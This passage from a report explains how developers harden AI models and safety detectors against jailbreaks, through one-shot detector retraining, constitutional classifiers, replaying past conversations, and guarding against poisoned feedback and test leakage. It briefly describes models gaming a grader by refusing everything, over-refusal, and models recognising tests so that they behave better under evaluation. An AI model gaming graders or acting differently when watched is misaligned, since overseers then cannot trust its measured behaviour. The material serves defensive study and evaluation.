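P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_c − r_r)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen, and a response with a 2-point lead has an 88% probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices more probable.

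With a reward signal, the developer keeps only the user's side of the conversation. During reinforcement learning, the chat model writes new replies and a grader scores them. The model can exploit gaps in the grading. For example, if the grader checks only for scam messages, a model that refuses everything gets the highest score.

All of these methods need harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones, to limit over-refusal. If the training data contained the 210 scam role-plays with refusals and no other role-play, a model that refused all role-play would fit the data perfectly. If the developer added the 190 harmless games with helpful answers, that model would be wrong on nearly half the examples. In preference data, the developer marks the helpful answer to a harmless game as chosen and a refusal as rejected.

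The developer also has to remove personal details and leave out conversations from users who haven't agreed to their use in training. Artificial examples with the same pattern can replace those conversations.

### Learning from one example

A report may contain only one example of a jailbreak. Peng and colleagues tested whether this is enough to retrain a detector. They took one successful example of each of six known jailbreak techniques, and a language model made 1,000 attempts per technique to write similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the detector, Meta's Llama Guard 2, on the examples, these variants and harmless prompts from WildChat.

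The average success rate across three chat models fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for altered forms that the detector had never seen. Much of the benefit came from the variants. Across both kinds of attack, the average success rate was 12% when the team trained on the examples without variants and about 1.3% when it trained on the full set.

The team also had a model write text-matching rules, which worked well on familiar forms of the attacks but lost much more of their effect on altered ones. Such rules are therefore useful on the first day, but the developer still needs to retrain the detector.

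Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly, probably partly because the harmless training and test prompts both came from WildChat. Refusals might rise more on another service. The experiment also assumed that the developer could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards, and nobody tried to evade the updated detector. The results show that one example can be enough to counter known techniques on 2024 models.

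Some attacks need many more examples than others. When Yang and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard, the hardest type of attack took 38 updates instead of the usual two. A developer can't know in advance how many examples an attack will need, so it should keep testing altered copies of the attack until the detection rate stops improving.

### Training detectors from written rules

A developer can also prepare for attacks that nobody has reported. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors that Anthropic trained from a "constitution", a written list of rules about permitted and restricted content. A language model uses the rules to write example requests and answers of both kinds. Software then translates, rewords and disguises them, and a model generates further attacks from descriptions of known techniques. When the developer finds a new harm or a case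 of over-refusal, it can edit the rules and generate new training data.

Anthropic used one detector for the user's request and another for the chat model's answer. The second updates its score with every token and can stop the answer partway through.

The company invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gave. But this version refused too many harmless requests to be practical for ordinary use. A later version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automatic tests, compared with 14% for the model without detectors. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

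The human testers attacked only the stricter version, so their failure doesn't show that the more practical version was equally robust. Anthropic has since said that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak. An increase of 0.38 percentage points in the refusal rate would also mean 38,000 more refusals a day on the invented service, where only 1,000 conversations are harmful.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how Anthropic reduced these costs. Anthropic first replaced the separate detectors with one that judges the answer together with the request, since some answers look harmless out of context. It then added a detector that needs less compute, which checks all traffic and passes only suspicious conversations to the more accurate one. In the final version, this added detector is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of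 numbers the chat model already produces while writing its answer.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | High-risk weaknesses found | Testers' attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer judged together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheaper detector added | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with the probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

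A high-risk weakness is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

The savings follow from a short formula. If the cheap detector costs c₁ per conversation, the accurate one costs c₂, and a share e of conversations goes on to the accurate one, the average cost is

c₁ + e · c₂

Without the probe, c₁ was about a third of c₂ and e was about 10%, so the average compute was about 0.43 · c₂. The probe uses almost no compute and passes 5.5% of traffic to the accurate detector, which reduces the average to about 0.055 · c₂, roughly an eighth as much. For those conversations, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the accurate detector at 0.45. Their mistakes overlap less than those of two ordinary detectors, so each can correct some of the other's errors.

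In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the final version refused 0.05%, about a third less than the previous generation's 0.073%. They also contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, which can make the improvement look larger. The two intermediate systems refused even less than the final version, which gave up some of that gain to use much less computation.

The evidence on robustness is also less certain than it appears from the table. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk weaknesses on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. Between some rounds, the team also changed the questions, the rewards and the chat model being protected. Encouragingly, no tester found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with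 the detector that needs less compute, using considerable effort and automated tools.

The reduction in cost is much better established, and it means a developer can afford to check all its traffic. The rules in these tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A detector for scams would probably make more mistakes, since honest people often ask for messages that resemble scams.

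### Testing a new model on earlier conversations

The developer also needs to know how a repaired model will behave with ordinary users. OpenAI's usual tests include "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these with replaying a random sample of earlier conversations through the new model. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. Replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, while the challenging prompts predicted it in 7, about as many as guessing would.

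A prompt that once caused a failure is a good test of whether the developer has fixed that failure, but a poor guide to how often users will encounter it, because the developer chose the prompt for being difficult. An evaluation set therefore needs both past incidents and a random sample of recent conversations.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the replay forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000 messages, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or about 6.7. The method can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The team finalised its forecasts before seeing the results from real use only for GPT‑5.4, and analysed the other releases in retrospect. Even the GPT‑5.4 forecasts relied on a software improvement made after the model's release.

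Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT‑5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of conversations from each set of traditional tests. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so a repair might appear to work only because the model has detected the test.

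The replay's largest error was 21-fold, but it would have been about 2.5-fold if the test software had matched the live service. This suggests that changes in users' requests between releases caused relatively little of the error. However, the finding covers a few months of one product, and a new feature could change requests much more.

Conversations are harder to replay accurately when the model uses tools. An unreleased model can't safely edit live files or send messages during a test, so the team had another model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had little information, a judge mistook the simulated version for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5% after the team supplied the original conversation, the matching code and records of earlier tool use, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell the versions apart.

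Outside evaluators usually can't see private conversations, so OpenAI has examined whether they could use public ones instead. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from public WildChat conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic. About 64% of the time, the WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less. These forecasts are useful for a rough outside check but too unreliable to decide a release.

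### How the loop can fail

A developer can learn only from attacks that somebody has noticed. Say users make 100 attempts with a familiar jailbreak and 100 with a new one, and the detector catches 90 of the familiar attempts and 10 of the new ones. Training data built from these catches would contain nine familiar attempts for every new one, although both are equally common. Each round of retraining on the detector's own labels can repeat the imbalance.

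The remedy is to collect examples that don't depend on the detector, from bounties, random samples and users' reactions. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) proposes having reasoning models search users' responses for signs of unknown failures. This could reveal mistakes that annoy users, but users whose jailbreaks succeed have no reason to complain. Testing how a suspicious prompt affects a model helps with those cases. In the experiment by Piet and colleagues, such tests caught several times as many unfamiliar attacks as the self-trained detector did.

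Users can also plant false feedback. Suppose 1,000 honest users each rate one answer on a sensitive subject and 70% approve. People who want the model to stop refusing then use 20 accounts to give 100 thumbs up each to answers that comply. The approval rate rises to 90%, and training on these ratings would favour compliance. Counting each account once brings the rate back to 71%. But someone with 5,380 accounts, the number that Anthropic says Moonshot used, could still raise it to 95%.

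A developer should therefore give little weight to ratings from new or linked accounts, and verify a user's correction before training on it. Developers can sometimes recognise linked accounts even when there are thousands of them, as Anthropic did when it traced the Moonshot accounts to one company. For refusals, it is safer to have trained reviewers decide which requests the model should answer, and to use ratings only to choose cases for review. An attacker could then waste the reviewers' time but couldn't directly change what the model learns.

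Repairs can create new problems. The new detector for Fable 5 flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, and The Decoder notes that users had already complained that the model was too restrictive. Tehabsim and colleagues found that adding examples of one jailbreak family can also weaken detection of others. To catch these problems before release, a developer can test every proposed repair on a fixed set of older jailbreaks, harmless requests that resemble them, and recent ordinary requests.

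There is some evidence that careful repairs limit the damage. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that listing permitted as well as restricted content in the rules was essential to limiting over-refusal. AdaptiveGuard's small updates changed its F1 score on ordinary prompts by no more than 0.4%, although the score may be less stable on a real service, where attacks are much rarer.

Test cases may also leak into the training data. Suppose a model handles 70 of a developer's 100 test jailbreaks, and then 40 of the 100 enter its training data. If it now passes all 40 of those and 42 of the other 60 (still 70%), its score rises to 82% although it is no better at handling new jailbreaks. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't solve this, because the model can learn almost as much from a reworded copy.

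Keeping whole accounts or families of jailbreaks out of the training data and using them for testing is safer. For one set of tests, Cunningham and colleagues used only conversations from testers whose work had never entered the training data. After Peng and colleagues retrained their detector, familiar forms of the attacks succeeded at 0.4% of the original rate, but altered forms succeeded at 6.4% of it. A test on familiar forms alone would have made the repair look far better than it was.

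Leaks can also happen when a developer adjusts settings. In one experiment, Cunningham and colleagues chose each detector's weight using results on the test set. Equal weights worked almost as well for the combination they preferred, so this probably made little difference. Replay tests carry a similar risk. OpenAI replays conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, so it has to make sure it hasn't already trained on them.

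### Models that keep learning

All these tests rely on the model staying the same after it passes them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if a model's weights changed continuously as people used it. The model would gradually diverge from the version that was tested, and the earlier results would no longer apply.

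A hypothetical coding assistant learns from satisfied users. Many people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, so the model learns to give in when users object. After thousands of such conversations, it refuses less often than it did in the tests, although nobody has attacked it. It could also acquire dangerous knowledge from security researchers, or learn to recognise tests and be more careful in them.

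The initiative acknowledges that continuous learning of this kind hasn't reached leading models at scale. Their developers still update the weights in separate steps and can test each new version. But a weaker form of the problem already exists, because detectors, thresholds and system prompts change between model releases. For example, OpenAI's safeguards for GPT‑5.5 changed after AISI tested them. AdaptiveGuard goes further by changing a detector's weights whenever an unusual message arrives.

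The risk from frequent updates adds up even if each update is low-risk. If every weekly update had a 1% chance of seriously weakening a safeguard, the chance of at least one such failure in a year would be 41%. Small losses can also accumulate. Suppose the developer accepts any update that lowers the refusal rate for harmful requests by less than one percentage point. If the rate falls by half a point each week, every update will pass, but the rate will have fallen by ten points after 20 weeks. The developer should therefore compare each new version with the last one that went through full testing, as well as with the version it replaces.

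The initiative suggests limiting how far a model can drift, logging what it has learned, and separating the parts that learn from the parts responsible for safe behaviour. It also hopes researchers will be able to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update, but acknowledges that the tools for this don't exist yet. None of these proposals is fully developed.

More frequent testing creates another difficulty, because a model that learns from all its conversations would also learn from the tests. A developer can exclude its own tests from training. Outside evaluators who pose as ordinary users would have to identify themselves to have their tests excluded, and the developer would then know which conversations were tests. The developer can avoid the problem by collecting proposed changes and releasing them in tested batches, but fixes then take longer to reach users.
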